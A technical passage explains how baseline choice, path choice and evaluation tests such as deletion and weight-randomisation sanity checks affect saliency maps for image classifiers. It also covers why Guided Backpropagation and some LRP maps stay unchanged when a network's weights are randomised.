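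Using a corrupted prompt, a second real text, as the baseline avoids part of this problem. For example, the prompt might be "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", with the Eiffel Tower replaced by the Colosseum in the corrupted version. IG can then explain why the model's score for "Paris" is higher on the first prompt than on the second. Researchers also apply this method to a language model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. They run the model on both prompts, record the activations and integrate gradients from one set to the other. Attribution patching is a faster version that multiplies the difference in activations by a gradient taken at one end only, so saturation can distort its results as it does those of Gradient × Input.

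With the corrupted prompt as the baseline, any activation that is the same for both prompts gets an attribution of exactly zero. The map therefore shows only what distinguishes Paris from Rome. A part of the model that detects that a city name should come next may be essential to the answer, but it will be missing from the map if it responds the same way to both prompts.

In *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, Cui and Fan (2026) argue that a baseline for inner activations should come from an actual input. They run a baseline image through the first part of the network and use the activations it produces. Setting all the inner activations to zero is simpler, but there may be no image that produces those zeros, which would leave it unclear what the input is being compared with. Requiring an actual input seems sensible, and a corrupted prompt meets the requirement because it is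 one.

### Averaging over many baselines

A single random baseline will match some pixels by accident, and averaging over many draws reduces the damage. Expected gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues, extends this to any distribution $D$ of baselines. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the definition:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

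$\mathbb{E}$ is the average over baselines $x'$ from $D$ and random positions $\alpha$ on the line. In practice, the user draws one baseline and one position, computes the gradient there, and repeats this a few hundred times. Each gradient takes as much computation as in IG, but the estimate converges more slowly. The attributions add up to the model's output at the input minus its average output over the baselines.

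$D$ is usually the training data. Using $D$ is different from averaging the training images into one baseline. Sarpong and Commey note that the average ImageNet image is a uniform grey, so it is another constant-colour baseline. Higgs and colleagues warn that when data have many variables, the average is often a state that never occurs.

Expected gradients averages attributions over several baselines, so the user has to choose a list of baselines and their weights instead of a single baseline, and the result depends on both. In the revenue example, $f = x_1 x_2$ at (2, 3), the baselines (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) gave price attributions of 3, 1.5 and 0, and sales attributions of 3, 4.5 and 6. With equal weights, expected gradients gives 1.5 to price and 4.5 to sales. If (0, 0) gets half the weight and the others a quarter each, price gets 1.875 and sales 4.125. If (0, 3) is added and all four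 baselines are weighted equally, price gets 2.625 and sales 3.375.

Training data are probably the least arbitrary distribution, since the network learned from them. But two users with the same network and image will still get different maps if they sample from different collections. Expected gradients also doesn't fully solve the problem of zero attributions. For a linear model, it gives $w_i(x_i - \bar{x}_i)$, where $\bar{x}_i$ is the average value of feature $i$ in the distribution. Black pixels now get nonzero attributions, but a feature at its average gets zero.

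With Gaussian noise as its baseline distribution, expected gradients closely resembles the version of SmoothGrad that multiplies gradients by the input. The main differences are that SmoothGrad multiplies by the whole noisy image rather than by the noise, and takes gradients only at the noisy image rather than along the line from baseline to input. Someone who uses SmoothGrad to clean up a saliency map may therefore be assuming, without knowing it, that missing pixels vary independently of their neighbours, although neighbouring pixels in real photos are strongly related.

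### Changing the path

Another remedy keeps the baseline but changes the path from it to the input. In *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021), Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues trace much of the noise in IG maps to the straight-line path. In one of their examples, the gradients stayed large after the score had levelled off, the effect that Miglani and colleagues measured. These gradients belong largely to pixels that have little to do with the prediction. They tend to point in similar directions from step to step, so they add up instead of cancelling out.

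Guided IG tries to avoid such regions by choosing the route as it goes:

1. Start at the baseline and compute the gradient for every pixel.
2. Among the pixels that haven't reached their final value, select the 10% whose gradients are smallest, ignoring sign.
3. Move only those pixels towards their final values, and credit each one with its gradient times the distance it moved.
4. Compute the gradients again and repeat until the image is complete.

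The attributions still add up to the change in score, as they do on any route. But the route now depends on the network, so linearity no longer holds in general. Each step also depends on the previous one, so the steps for one image can't run in parallel as they can with IG.

Guided IG's attributions still depend on the baseline, and can depend on it more than IG's do. In the revenue example with a baseline of (1, 0), the gradient is 0 for price and 1 for sales, so price moves first and gets no credit, and sales then gets all 6. With a baseline of (0, 1), sales moves first and price gets all 6. Both baselines have an output of 0. IG's attributions differ less between the two, with 1.5 for price and 4.5 for sales under the first baseline, and 4 for price and 2 for sales under the second.

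Kapishnikov and colleagues scored each method on how well its attributions picked out regions that people had marked, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They used three baselines: black, an average over black and white, and an average over two random images. They also tested a version with 20 "anchors", points where the route must return to the straight line.

| Images and method | Black | Black and white | Two random |
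| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ImageNet photos, IG | 0.655 | 0.667 | 0.689 |
| ImageNet photos, Guided IG | 0.712 | 0.738 | 0.722 |
| ImageNet photos, Guided IG with 20 anchors | 0.696 | 0.714 | 0.704 |
| Retinal scans, IG | 0.833 | 0.824 | 0.791 |
| Retinal scans, Guided IG | 0.619 | 0.544 | 0.510 |
| Retinal scans, Guided IG with 20 anchors | 0.863 | 0.850 | 0.792 |

Guided IG beats IG on photos with every baseline, but without anchors it drops almost to chance on the retinal scans. For IG itself, two random images are the best baseline on photos and the worst on scans. The exact figures deserve little weight, because there were only 165 scans and the measure is valid only if the network relies on the same parts of an image as people do. Even so, the reversal makes it hard to recommend one baseline for all images.

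*FRInGe* (2026) goes further and removes the baseline image from the user's choices. The user specifies a prediction instead, normally one that gives all classes the same probability. The method then works backwards from the input:

1. Compute the network's prediction for the image.
2. Plan a gradual route from this prediction to the uniform one. The square roots of a set of probabilities form a point on a sphere, and the route is the shortest arc between the two points. (From 90% and 10%, the halfway point on the way to 50% and 50% is about 72% and 28%.)
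3. Change the image in small steps so that its prediction follows the route. Limits on each step and a penalty on rough changes discourage the method from fooling the network with faint speckle.
4. Add up gradient times movement along the series of images, and reverse the sign so that the attributions run from the last image to the original.

The last image is in effect the baseline, and the attributions add up to the score at the input minus the score at that image. The model's prediction for this image may not be quite uniform. The image also depends on the step limits and the smoothness penalty, and *FRInGe*'s results were particularly sensitive to both settings. The uniform prediction is a choice too, since a user could equally well specify a tie between two classes. *FRInGe*'s choice is easier to justify than a baseline such as black, but the method adds several technical settings that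 are harder for a reader to judge.

### A fixed baseline still leaves a choice

People who agree on the baseline can still disagree about the attributions. Suppose a shop has $x_1 = 1$ left shoe and $x_2 = 3$ right shoes. It can sell $\min(x_1, x_2)$ pairs, which is the function for which IG and the Shapley value gave different attributions earlier. The natural baseline is no shoes.

IG gives left shoes all the credit. They are scarcer than right shoes at every point on the line $(\alpha, 3\alpha)$, so the gradient for right shoes is always 0. The Shapley value gives ½ to each, because the kind added second completes the pair and gets the credit, and each kind is second in one of the two orders.

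Both answers make sense. IG's answer helps someone decide what to order next, since only another left shoe would make another pair. The Shapley value reflects that a pair needs both shoes. Both methods use the same baseline, which is hard to dispute, so even a perfect argument for a particular baseline wouldn't settle which answer to report.

Even with the baseline and path fixed, attributions depend on how the change in output at each step is divided among the features. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes path methods as dividing it according to a set of weights. IG's weights are roughly proportional to the gradients, while a method called IDGI uses the squared gradients. The weights sum to 1, so the attributions always add up to the total change in output. For the revenue example with a baseline of (0, 0) and the same straight line,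 IG gives 3 and 3, while squared gradients give about 4.2 and 1.8.

### Comparing baselines by deleting pixels

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* tested each baseline with a deletion test, using Inception V4 and 1,000 correctly classified images. The test replaced the removed pixels with either an average value or a blurred version of themselves.

Training images and uniform noise did better than most of the other baselines. The blurred baseline matched them when the test removed pixels by blurring. A second test removed a whole box around the map's centre of mass, because neighbouring pixels can reveal the value of a single missing one. In this test, all the baselines scored about the same, and only slightly better than a random map. This may reflect how photographs are composed more than the quality of the baselines, since the object is usually in the middle of the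 picture, and so is a random map's centre of mass.

Choosing a baseline by eye, according to which map highlights the object most clearly, is risky. The same article shows this using MNIST digits with a patch added in the top left corner. The patch's brightness reveals the digit, ranging from black for 0 to white for 9. A network trained on these images was over 99% accurate, and removing the patch from the test images confirmed that the network relied heavily on it. An edge detector outlines the digit neatly without using the network at all, while expected gradients with training data correctly highlights the patch, even though that looks wrong to a person.

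The choice of baseline also matters in this example. The patch for the digit 0 is black, so IG with a black baseline would give it an attribution of exactly zero on every image of a 0, even though its blackness reveals the digit. Expected gradients compares the patch with the brighter patches on other digits, so it can give the patch a nonzero attribution. Training data are clearly a better baseline than black on this task, but we know this only because someone planted the clue. With a different clue, such as a patch of average brightness, the advantage could shrink or disappear.

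Some researchers also delete the pixels from the training images and retrain the network, so that it is used to images with missing pixels. But retraining can make a correct attribution look wrong. If two features carry the same information and the original network used only the first, a good attribution method will give all the credit to the first. When that feature is deleted, the retrained network can use the second instead and lose no accuracy.

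### Deletion tests need a baseline too

In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) ran the deletion test with 11 kinds of replacement value, including single values, noise, local averages and shuffled pixels. They used the classifier ResNet50, more than 2,000 ImageNet images and over 15 attribution methods. The ranking of the methods changed greatly from one replacement to another, so a researcher could make a favoured method look good by choosing a suitable replacement.

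They also prove that this happens even in linear models. When the test replaces deleted features with zeros, IG and Gradient × Input get the best possible score, but when it adds uniform noise to them, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad do. The two investments from the linear case above show why. Setting the first investment, 100,000 dollars, to zero removes 105,000 dollars from the predicted capital, far more than the second investment contributes. But the same small amount of noise changes the prediction more when added to the second investment, because its weight is larger. Replacing features with zeros measures total contributions and adding noise measures sensitivity, so methods score best on the test that measures the same thing they do.

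In a linear model, replacing feature $i$ with the value $x'_i$ lowers the output by $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, which is exactly the attribution that IG gives the feature with $x'$ as its baseline. The best deletion order is the one that causes the largest drops first. The baseline that scores best is therefore the one that matches the tester's chosen fill value, such as a black baseline when the test fills in black or an average baseline when it fills in the average.

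Real networks aren't linear, but they show signs of the same effect. One is the blurred baseline's good result in the blur test. Another is in *FRInGe*, which uses blur for its insertion and deletion tests. Blur IG, whose path gradually sharpens a blurred image, leads on both. On ResNet-18, it scores 0.563 for insertion, against 0.492 for *FRInGe*'s own method and 0.415 for IG. *FRInGe* acknowledges that the match between Blur IG's path and the test may partly explain this. That caution comes from a competitor, but it is right, and it also applies to Kim and colleagues' scores, in which the best baseline differed from method to method.

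The insertion test's ranking of methods changed much less with the replacement, but that may not make the test more dependable. Insertion starts from an image made entirely of replacement values, and Picard and colleagues found that on average 80% of the score came from images far from anything in the training data. They think the test mainly rewards methods that quickly turn a strange image into a more normal one. If so, the rankings agree about something other than what the test is meant to measure.

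Picard and colleagues want a replacement that removes information without making the image look unusual to the network. None of the existing options did both, and those that removed more information generally produced stranger images. Software that fills gaps with realistic content can restore the information that was removed. For example, if a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, deleting the snow and filling the gap realistically puts the snow back.

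Their own solution is to compute an image that makes all the inputs to the network's last layer zero. It did better on both criteria than the existing options. However, they measured information by the size of the network's outputs, and zero inputs to the last layer almost guarantee small outputs. The image also looks very different for each network, so it's unclear how to compare maps from two networks with different baselines.

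### Rules for choosing a baseline

*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* sets three conditions for the baseline of a two-class network. The baseline should lie on the decision boundary, where both classes have a probability of 0.5, and it should resemble the training data. It should also be the closest such point to the input, so that the line between them doesn't cross the boundary anywhere else.

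The accompanying algorithm starts from an example and moves it towards a random training example of the less likely class. If the prediction overshoots, it moves back towards the other class, taking smaller steps as the probability approaches 0.5. Repeating this gives a set of boundary points, and the user picks the closest. On four synthetic datasets, the points agreed with the boundary that two other tools found, except on a spiral-shaped dataset, where one of the tools failed.

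The algorithm finds the boundary, but that doesn't show that the closest point on it is the best baseline. The main evidence offered is that the attributions all come out positive, which the closest-point rule guarantees in a linear model. Suppose the score is $F = 2x_1 + x_2$, the input is (3, −1), and the boundary is at $F = 0$. The closest boundary point is (1, −2), which gives attributions of 4 and 1. The point (0, 0) is also on the boundary, and it gives 6 and −1. Both pairs add up to the score of 5. For a linear model, the closest-point rule always divides the score in proportion to the squared weights, here 80% and 20%, whatever the input, so it can never show that a feature counted against the predicted class.

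The rule also depends on units. If someone records $x_2$ in units half as large, its value doubles, its weight halves, and the split changes from 4 and 1 to about 4.7 and 0.3, although the measured quantity is the same. Affine scale invariance was meant to exclude this kind of dependence. A further worry with photos is that the closest boundary point may be the same photo with a tiny change that disrupts the network's classification. The condition about resembling the training data is supposed to prevent this, but synthetic data can't show whether it does. The guidelines are reasonable advice for someone who wants to know what separates a case from the other class, but the evidence doesn't establish the claim that they identify an optimal baseline.

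Cui and Fan reject the advice to look for a baseline with a near-zero score, because it doesn't work for networks that locate objects. Such a network outputs the coordinates of boxes, and it does so even for a completely black image. They argue that the user may choose any input as the baseline, provided that the attributions are read as explaining the difference between two outputs. This fits the view that the choice of baseline determines which question the attributions answer. Their point about coordinates is a good one, since coordinates of zero refer to a corner of the image, which isn't a neutral output.

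They still prefer an all-zero image, arguing that people and networks both treat zero as the natural starting point for pixels. This is doubtful for networks, because when Picard and colleagues fed their classifier images made entirely of replacement values, it confidently predicted a class for most kinds of replacement.

Cui and Fan also propose judging explanations by "attribution error", which is another name for the completeness gap. It is useful for checking the number of steps, but it can't help choose a baseline, because every baseline in the revenue example has an error of zero.

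## What did the 2018 randomisation tests do, and which methods failed?

Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, recomputed the saliency map for the same image and compared it with the original map. Unlike a deletion test, this leaves the image unchanged, so nobody has to choose what replaces a missing pixel. The test also doesn't require knowing the correct attributions.

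A network's weights hold what it has learned. If a method produces the same map with random weights as with the trained ones, the map contains no information about what the network learned. Suppose a developer suspects that a network for reading X-rays relies on a hospital's label in the corner of the image. If the map would look the same for an untrained network, the developer can't use it to confirm the suspicion or rule it out, however convincing it looks.

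Every saliency method has invariances, which are changes to the model or the data that don't alter its maps. An invariance rules a method out only for tasks that depend on what the method ignores. Debugging is one such task for methods that ignore the model's weights. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, give the example of a coding error that resets some of a network's weights. A map that doesn't depend on those weights would never reveal the error.

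If the map changes, the method passes, but neither version of the map is necessarily correct. A program that ignored the network and drew new random noise each time would also pass. Sarpong and Commey therefore call the tests necessary but not sufficient.

### Randomising the weights

The parameter randomisation test has two forms. Cascading randomisation starts at the output layer and works towards the input, randomising one more layer at each stage and leaving the earlier ones random. The test compares the map from each stage with the original. The single-layer form randomises one layer and keeps the others as trained, which helps to isolate the layers a method depends on.

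The first stage of the cascade randomises only the weights that combine features into class scores. The lower layers still detect the same edges and textures, but the network's predictions are already worthless. A map that is supposed to explain those predictions should therefore change at this stage, not only at the last.

For photos, Adebayo and colleagues used Inception v3, trained on ImageNet, which has the correct label among its top five guesses 93.9% of the time. They divided the network into 17 blocks and randomised them one after another, including the biases and the variables that rescale signals between layers. They also used a small convolutional network and a small multi-layer perceptron, in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. Each was trained on MNIST digits and on Fashion MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. They drew the new weights from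 a bell curve with its extremes cut off, and got the same results with a uniform distribution.

The main comparison covered the gradient, SmoothGrad, Gradient × Input, Guided Backpropagation, GradCAM, Guided GradCAM, IG, and IG smoothed in the manner of SmoothGrad.

### Shuffling the labels

The label randomisation test checks whether a saliency map depends on the connection between images and their labels. The researchers shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7 and the next 3 labelled 0, and trained new networks on the shuffled data. Each network reached over 95% accuracy on its training set by memorising the labels, but did no better than guessing on test images because the labels followed no rule it could learn.

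Adebayo and colleagues then made maps of the same test images with the network trained on randomised labels and with one trained on the true labels. They compare randomising the labels to assigning diagnoses to CT scans at random. If a method's maps stay the same when the diagnoses are random, they can't explain how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

The label test is less clear-cut than the parameter test, because both networks have learned something. A peer reviewer of the paper by Adebayo and colleagues pointed out that the features that help a network memorise an image could also help to classify it. The two maps could then be similar even if the saliency method worked correctly. The label test also covered only MNIST and Fashion MNIST, whose images are mostly simple shapes on a black background.

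### Measuring how alike two maps are

Both tests need a way to decide whether a map has changed, and the choice of method strongly affected the results. Adebayo and colleagues first rescaled every map to run from −1 to 1. They acknowledge that this loses the total of the attributions and so can hide properties such as IG's completeness, but they think it doesn't change how people see the map. They then used four measures to compare the maps.

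Two of them are versions of the Spearman rank correlation, which compares the order of the pixels and ignores the size of the attributions. If $d_i$ is the difference between pixel $i$'s rank in one map and its rank in the other, and there are $n$ pixels with no ties, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}.$$

The rank correlation between two maps is 1 if they order the pixels the same way, −1 if the order is reversed, and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. One version uses signed maps and ranks pixels from the most positive attribution to the most negative, while the other uses unsigned maps and ranks pixels by absolute value.

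The signed and unsigned rank correlations can be very different. Suppose five pixels have attributions of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 in the trained network and −5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 in the random one. The absolute values are identical, so the unsigned correlation is 1. In the signed maps, the first pixel drops from first place to last and the others each move up one. The squared rank differences are 16, 1, 1, 1 and 1, totalling 20, so the signed correlation is $1 - 120/120 = 0$. A map that shows only absolute values would look the same for both networks, although the most important pixel counts for the class in the trained network and against it in the random one.

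The other two measures compared the maps as pictures. The structural similarity index (SSIM) slid a window five pixels wide over both maps and compared brightness, contrast and pattern at each position, with 1 for identical pictures. The fourth measure used histograms of oriented gradients (HOG), where "gradient" means a change of brightness across the picture, not a gradient of the network. It divided each map into squares of 16 by 16 pixels, measured how strongly the brightness changed in each direction within each square, and computed the ordinary correlation between the two sets of measurements. *Playing the network backward* (2026), which reran the cascading test on newer methods, describes this as similarity in the orientation of local structure. Two maps with the same outlines score high even if their pixels rank differently.

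Adebayo and colleagues compared gradient, IG and Gradient × Input maps of 50 ImageNet photos with random noise to find out how unrelated maps score. All four measures were within 0.005 of zero. Two maps of pure noise also scored about zero, except that two maps of uniform noise had a HOG correlation of 0.078. So the measures don't give every pair of maps a high score. But because noise contains no shapes, these comparisons don't show how high two maps of the same photo would score just because both contain shapes from the photo.

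An earlier workshop paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), shows how much the results depend on the choice of measure. It used only rank correlation, averaged over 200 images per dataset, on the grounds that an explanation is useful mainly for how it ranks the parts of an input. For both the gradient and IG, the correlation fell at first and then held steady through the middle blocks of Inception v3, though the gradient changed more than any other method as the randomisation approached the lower layers. The paper concluded that these methods in general lack sensitivity to parameter values. The longer paper, written partly in response to criticism from two of IG's inventors, added the other measures and the comparison of signed with unsigned maps, and found that the gradient passes.

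### Which maps changed with the weights

The cascading results for Inception v3 were as follows:

| Method | What the maps looked like | What the measures showed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | Changed | Signed rank correlation fell to about 0 |
| GradCAM | Changed | SSIM among the highest of all the methods |
| Guided Backpropagation | No change reported (later corrected) | SSIM among the highest |
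| Guided GradCAM | No change reported | SSIM among the highest |
| IG and Gradient × Input | The object stayed visible through several blocks | Unsigned rank correlation, SSIM and HOG reflected the visual similarity, but signed rank correlation fell to about 0 |

Adebayo and colleagues say that the gradient and GradCAM pass and that Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM fail, but they don't classify the remaining methods as either. Randomising single layers gave similar results. The maps from the two guided methods stayed almost the same whichever layer was randomised, and the maps from IG and Gradient × Input kept the visible structure of the input.

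GradCAM passes, but someone who relied on SSIM alone would have failed it, because by that measure its maps were about as stable as those of the two methods that fail. This may be because a GradCAM map is a coarse grid enlarged to the size of the photo. Most five-pixel windows are then almost uniform in the maps from before and after randomisation, and look alike even if the bright area has moved. If so, SSIM is a poor measure for GradCAM.

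IG and Gradient × Input gave mixed results. In the paper's example, a photo of a junco (a small North American bird), the bird's shape is still recognisable in their maps after several blocks of the network have been randomised, so a person looking at the maps would have little reason to suspect that the network was broken. However, the signed correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. On Inception v3, the correlation curves for IG, Gradient × Input and the plain gradient coincide, so by this measure IG depends on the weights as much as the plain gradient, which passes. Whether IG failed the test is therefore disputed, and the answer depends partly on whether the sign of an attribution counts as part of the explanation.

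The 2018 paper presents these comparisons as curves. For actual numbers, a recent example is *FedXCrop* (2026), which applied the cascading test to a network that detects crop diseases. It used 40 images of apple leaves and reports the average Spearman correlation with the original map:

| Layers with random weights | GradCAM | SmoothGrad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier (output layer) | 0.39 | 0.75 |
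| + last feature block | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| + blocks 14–17 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| + blocks 10–13 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| + blocks 6–9 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| + blocks 0–5 (whole network) | 0.18 | 0.26 |

GradCAM's map changes a lot at the first stage of randomisation, as a good explanation should. SmoothGrad's map barely changes until four more blocks are randomised, and *FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails. For both methods, the map's similarity to the original stays above zero even when no trained weights are left.

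The word "partly" is needed because the original test requires the map to change substantially but doesn't specify how much change counts as a pass. A correlation of 0.18 is well below 1 but far above the scores for random noise.

The ranking of methods also depends on the network. *Playing the network backward* randomised all the layers of two common classifiers and measured how much of its original pixel ranking each method kept. On VGG-16, the ε-rule version of LRP kept the most, with a similarity of 0.34. On ResNet-50, IG and LayerCAM kept the most, followed closely by two versions of LRP at about 0.25. LayerCAM therefore did about as badly as IG on ResNet-50, although it is a relative of GradCAM, which passed the 2018 tests.

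### The X-rays and the correction

In the 2018 paper, Adebayo and colleagues trained an Inception v4 network to estimate children's ages from hand X-rays, as radiologists do, using images from a Radiological Society of North America competition. They made a Guided Backpropagation map of one X-ray, then randomised every weight in the network and made the map again. They describe the two maps as "virtually indistinguishable". The second map still outlined the bones neatly, so a doctor could not have told from it that the network had lost everything it learned in training.

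This example fitted the paper's incorrect claim that Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM show no change at all, however badly the network is damaged. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) got different Guided Backpropagation maps when they repeated the test in *When Explanations Lie*, and they confirmed a bug in the original code. The bug had kept both methods' maps the same when the randomisation reached the early layers, which are nearest the input.

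Adebayo and colleagues have since published a correction alongside their code. Guided Backpropagation's map still doesn't depend on the weights of the higher layers, but randomising the lower layers distorts it. Even with a completely random network, the map strongly resembles the input image. They say their overall findings are unchanged. They don't mention the X-rays in the correction, but because the X-ray network was random down to its early layers, the bug may partly explain the near-perfect match between the two maps.

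The corrected result is still serious, because the higher layers turn visual patterns into a decision, and a method that ignores them can't explain why the network chose one class over another. Sixt and colleagues found further support for it when they ran the cascading test on VGG-16 with 200 images. The methods split clearly into groups. In one group, which included Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP, the SSIM stayed close to 1 even after the test had randomised the weights of some convolutional layers. The 2018 paper had reported only Guided Backpropagation and its variant as failures. All the methods in this group replace the true gradient with modified rules for the backward pass. DeepLIFT was the only method with such rules that passed.

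The tests are weaker evidence against Guided GradCAM than against Guided Backpropagation. Guided GradCAM's map is the product of the GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation maps, so it should have changed when the GradCAM map changed. A peer reviewer for Adebayo and colleagues noticed that the Guided GradCAM pictures in the submitted draft looked identical to the Guided Backpropagation pictures beside them. They were nonzero even in a corner where GradCAM gave zero, although the product should be zero wherever GradCAM is zero. That points to a coding error rather than a property of the method.

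### Which maps changed with the labels

In the label test, the maps of the gradient and SmoothGrad changed substantially. GradCAM's maps changed too, and their highlighted areas became more disconnected.

Guided Backpropagation's maps also changed visibly, so it did better here than in the parameter test. But for a network trained on shuffled labels, its map of a handwritten 0 still gave positive attributions to most of the digit. This map looks like a sensible explanation of why the image is a 0, even though the network could not have learned what a 0 is.

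After randomisation, many IG and Gradient × Input attributions changed sign, but the shape of the digit remained. Adebayo and colleagues think an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate explanations. The effect was strongest on MNIST, where the background pixels are zero, but it also appeared on Fashion MNIST. With a black baseline, black pixels get zero attribution whatever the network has learned, so part of the digit's outline was bound to survive. The visual similarity on MNIST is therefore weaker evidence against IG than it looks.

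### The comparison with an edge detector

An edge detector marks the places where an image's brightness changes sharply. It uses no network or training data, so randomising weights or shuffling labels can't affect it. Adebayo and colleagues compared an edge detector's output on photos of a junco, some corn and a wheaten terrier with saliency maps from Inception v3. Some of the saliency maps looked strikingly like the edge detector's output. By SSIM, the closest were those of Guided Backpropagation and its variants, whose maps also changed least in the parameter test.

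This helps explain why people trusted such maps. The edges in a photo of a bird trace its outline, the part of the image most people expect a bird classifier to use. Adebayo and colleagues warn of confirmation bias, since viewers who expect the network to use certain features will tend to find them in the picture.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also ran the methods on copies of the photos with everything except the edges blacked out. The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM looked much the same as they did for the original photos, and the paper concludes that saliency methods mostly use the edges of the image. That conclusion seems too broad, because the similarity was judged by eye and concerned only these two methods.

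Two peer reviewers objected to comparing saliency maps with the output of an edge detector. One saw nothing surprising in maps that resemble edges and shapes, since networks do process them. The other noted that the paper's illustrative one-layer network is little more than an edge detector, so a map full of edges might describe it correctly. Both objections seem right, because a faithful map of a network that relied on outlines would show outlines. The resemblance counts against Guided Backpropagation only because its map also stays the same when the weights in the network's higher layers are randomised.

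### What the results rule out

Adebayo and colleagues argue that a method that fails is unsuitable for any task that depends on the model or its training, such as debugging a model, finding outliers in the data, or explaining the relationship the model learned between inputs and outputs. They allow that such a method could have other uses. Even an untrained network processes an image in a particular way because of its architecture, and a map that reflects only this could help someone study the architecture.

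"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" also concludes that looking at maps is a poor way to judge a saliency method. The results for IG and Gradient × Input support this well, because after randomisation the maps still looked right even though the signs of the attributions were unrelated to those of the trained network. This conclusion doesn't depend on the Guided Backpropagation result that needed correcting.

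The gradient and GradCAM pass the tests, but the paper doesn't claim that this makes their explanations good. One reviewer wrote that the tests could identify bad explanations but couldn't really identify good ones, and another asked which methods the authors would recommend. The published version reports which methods passed and failed but doesn't recommend any. It describes the tests as a step towards more rigorous evaluation, "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

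Its abstract makes a stronger claim, that some saliency methods are "independent both of the model and of the data generating process". After the correction, this is too strong for Guided Backpropagation, whose maps depend on the lower layers' weights and changed visibly when the labels were shuffled. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that even the narrower conclusions don't fully follow from the experiments, because the choice of tasks may have influenced the results.

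## Why can a map survive the loss of the trained weights?

Guided Backpropagation and IG maps both kept showing a recognisable bird as the test randomised one layer after another, but for different reasons. In Guided Backpropagation, the backward pass loses most of the information from the upper layers before it reaches the pixels. IG keeps that information but multiplies it by the difference between the image and the baseline, so the image itself appears in the map. Convolutional layers can add to both effects, because they respond to edges even before training.

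### How Guided Backpropagation copies the image

*A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) proves that Guided Backpropagation approximately reproduces the input image when the network's weights are random. The proof uses a network with one layer of filters, a ReLU and a final layer that computes the class scores. All the weights are drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $c$.

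A filter $w$ responds to a small image patch with pixel values $y$ only if $w \cdot y$ is positive, which means that $w$ lies within 90 degrees of $y$. Random filters point in all directions, and the ReLU keeps the half that meet this condition. In the average of many such filters, the components at right angles to $y$ cancel out, which leaves a vector along $y$, a scaled copy of the patch.

Whether this copy reaches the map depends on $V$, the weight that connects each filter's response to the class score. The plain gradient adds up $V w$ over the active filters. Since $V$ is negative as often as positive, the copies cancel and leave noise. Guided Backpropagation sets negative signals to zero, so it uses $V^+$, which equals $V$ when $V$ is positive and 0 otherwise. Nothing then cancels the copies:

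$$\mathbb{E}\big[V^+\, w\, \mathbf{1}(w \cdot y > 0)\big] = \frac{c^2}{2\pi}\, \frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}(w \cdot y > 0)$ is 1 for active filters and 0 for the rest. The right-hand side depends on the patch and the overall size of the weights, but not on the class. Adding up the overlapping patches gives a rough copy of the image, whichever class the map is supposed to explain. Nie and colleagues extend the argument to deeper random networks, and their map from a random VGG-16 reproduced the fine detail of a photo of a cat.

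In a trained network, the recovery is only partial. Trained filters no longer point in all directions, so some patches activate none of them and drop out of the map. First-layer filters typically respond to edges, and later layers remove more of the background. This leaves a clean outline of the object, which looks like a good explanation.

To find out which layers do this filtering, Nie and colleagues loaded the trained weights of VGG-16 only up to a certain layer and left the layers above it random. The map looked almost the same as the fully trained network's when the convolutional layers were trained and only the fully connected layers at the top were random. Randomising only the first convolutional layer blurred the map. This fits the corrected 2018 result, in which Guided Backpropagation depended on the lower layers but not the higher ones.

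They also tested the maps without randomising anything. A tiny change to a photo of a panda made VGG-16 classify it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a lot, while the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same. Across 10,000 images, changing the class being explained also altered the gradient map far more than the Guided Backpropagation map. So the insensitivity isn't caused by randomising the weights.

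### How positive contributions blur together

A second group of methods loses information from the upper layers for a different reason. One version of LRP counts only positive contributions when it divides up the class score. Each layer's division is then a matrix with no negative entries, and the backward pass multiplies these matrices together. Sixt and colleagues proved that such products tend towards a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting signal into the same pattern, apart from its overall size and sign.

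An example with two units per layer shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose each unit passes two thirds of its share to the unit directly below it and one third to the other. Leaving out the factor of ⅓, the matrix for one layer is

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad\text{and for four layers it is}\qquad A^4 = \begin{pmatrix} 41 & 40 \\ 40 & 41 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If the class score starts entirely on the first unit, the signal (1, 0) comes out as (41, 40). If it starts entirely on the second, the signal (0, 1) comes out as (40, 41). Both results divide the score almost evenly, with 50.6% on the unit where it started and 49.4% on the other. The cosine similarity of the two signals, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, rises from 0 at the start to 0.8 after one layer and 0.9997 after four. Software rescales a map before displaying it, so nobody would see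 the difference.

A map can survive the loss of the trained weights because each layer produces weighted averages of the same few positive patterns, so the possible results become more alike with every layer. Randomising the top of the network changes the starting signal, but the layers below turn it into nearly the same pattern as before by the time it reaches the pixels. Sometimes the most visible effect was a change of sign, because the class score had become negative. Sixt and colleagues allowed for this by also measuring the similarity with the new map inverted and reporting the higher value.

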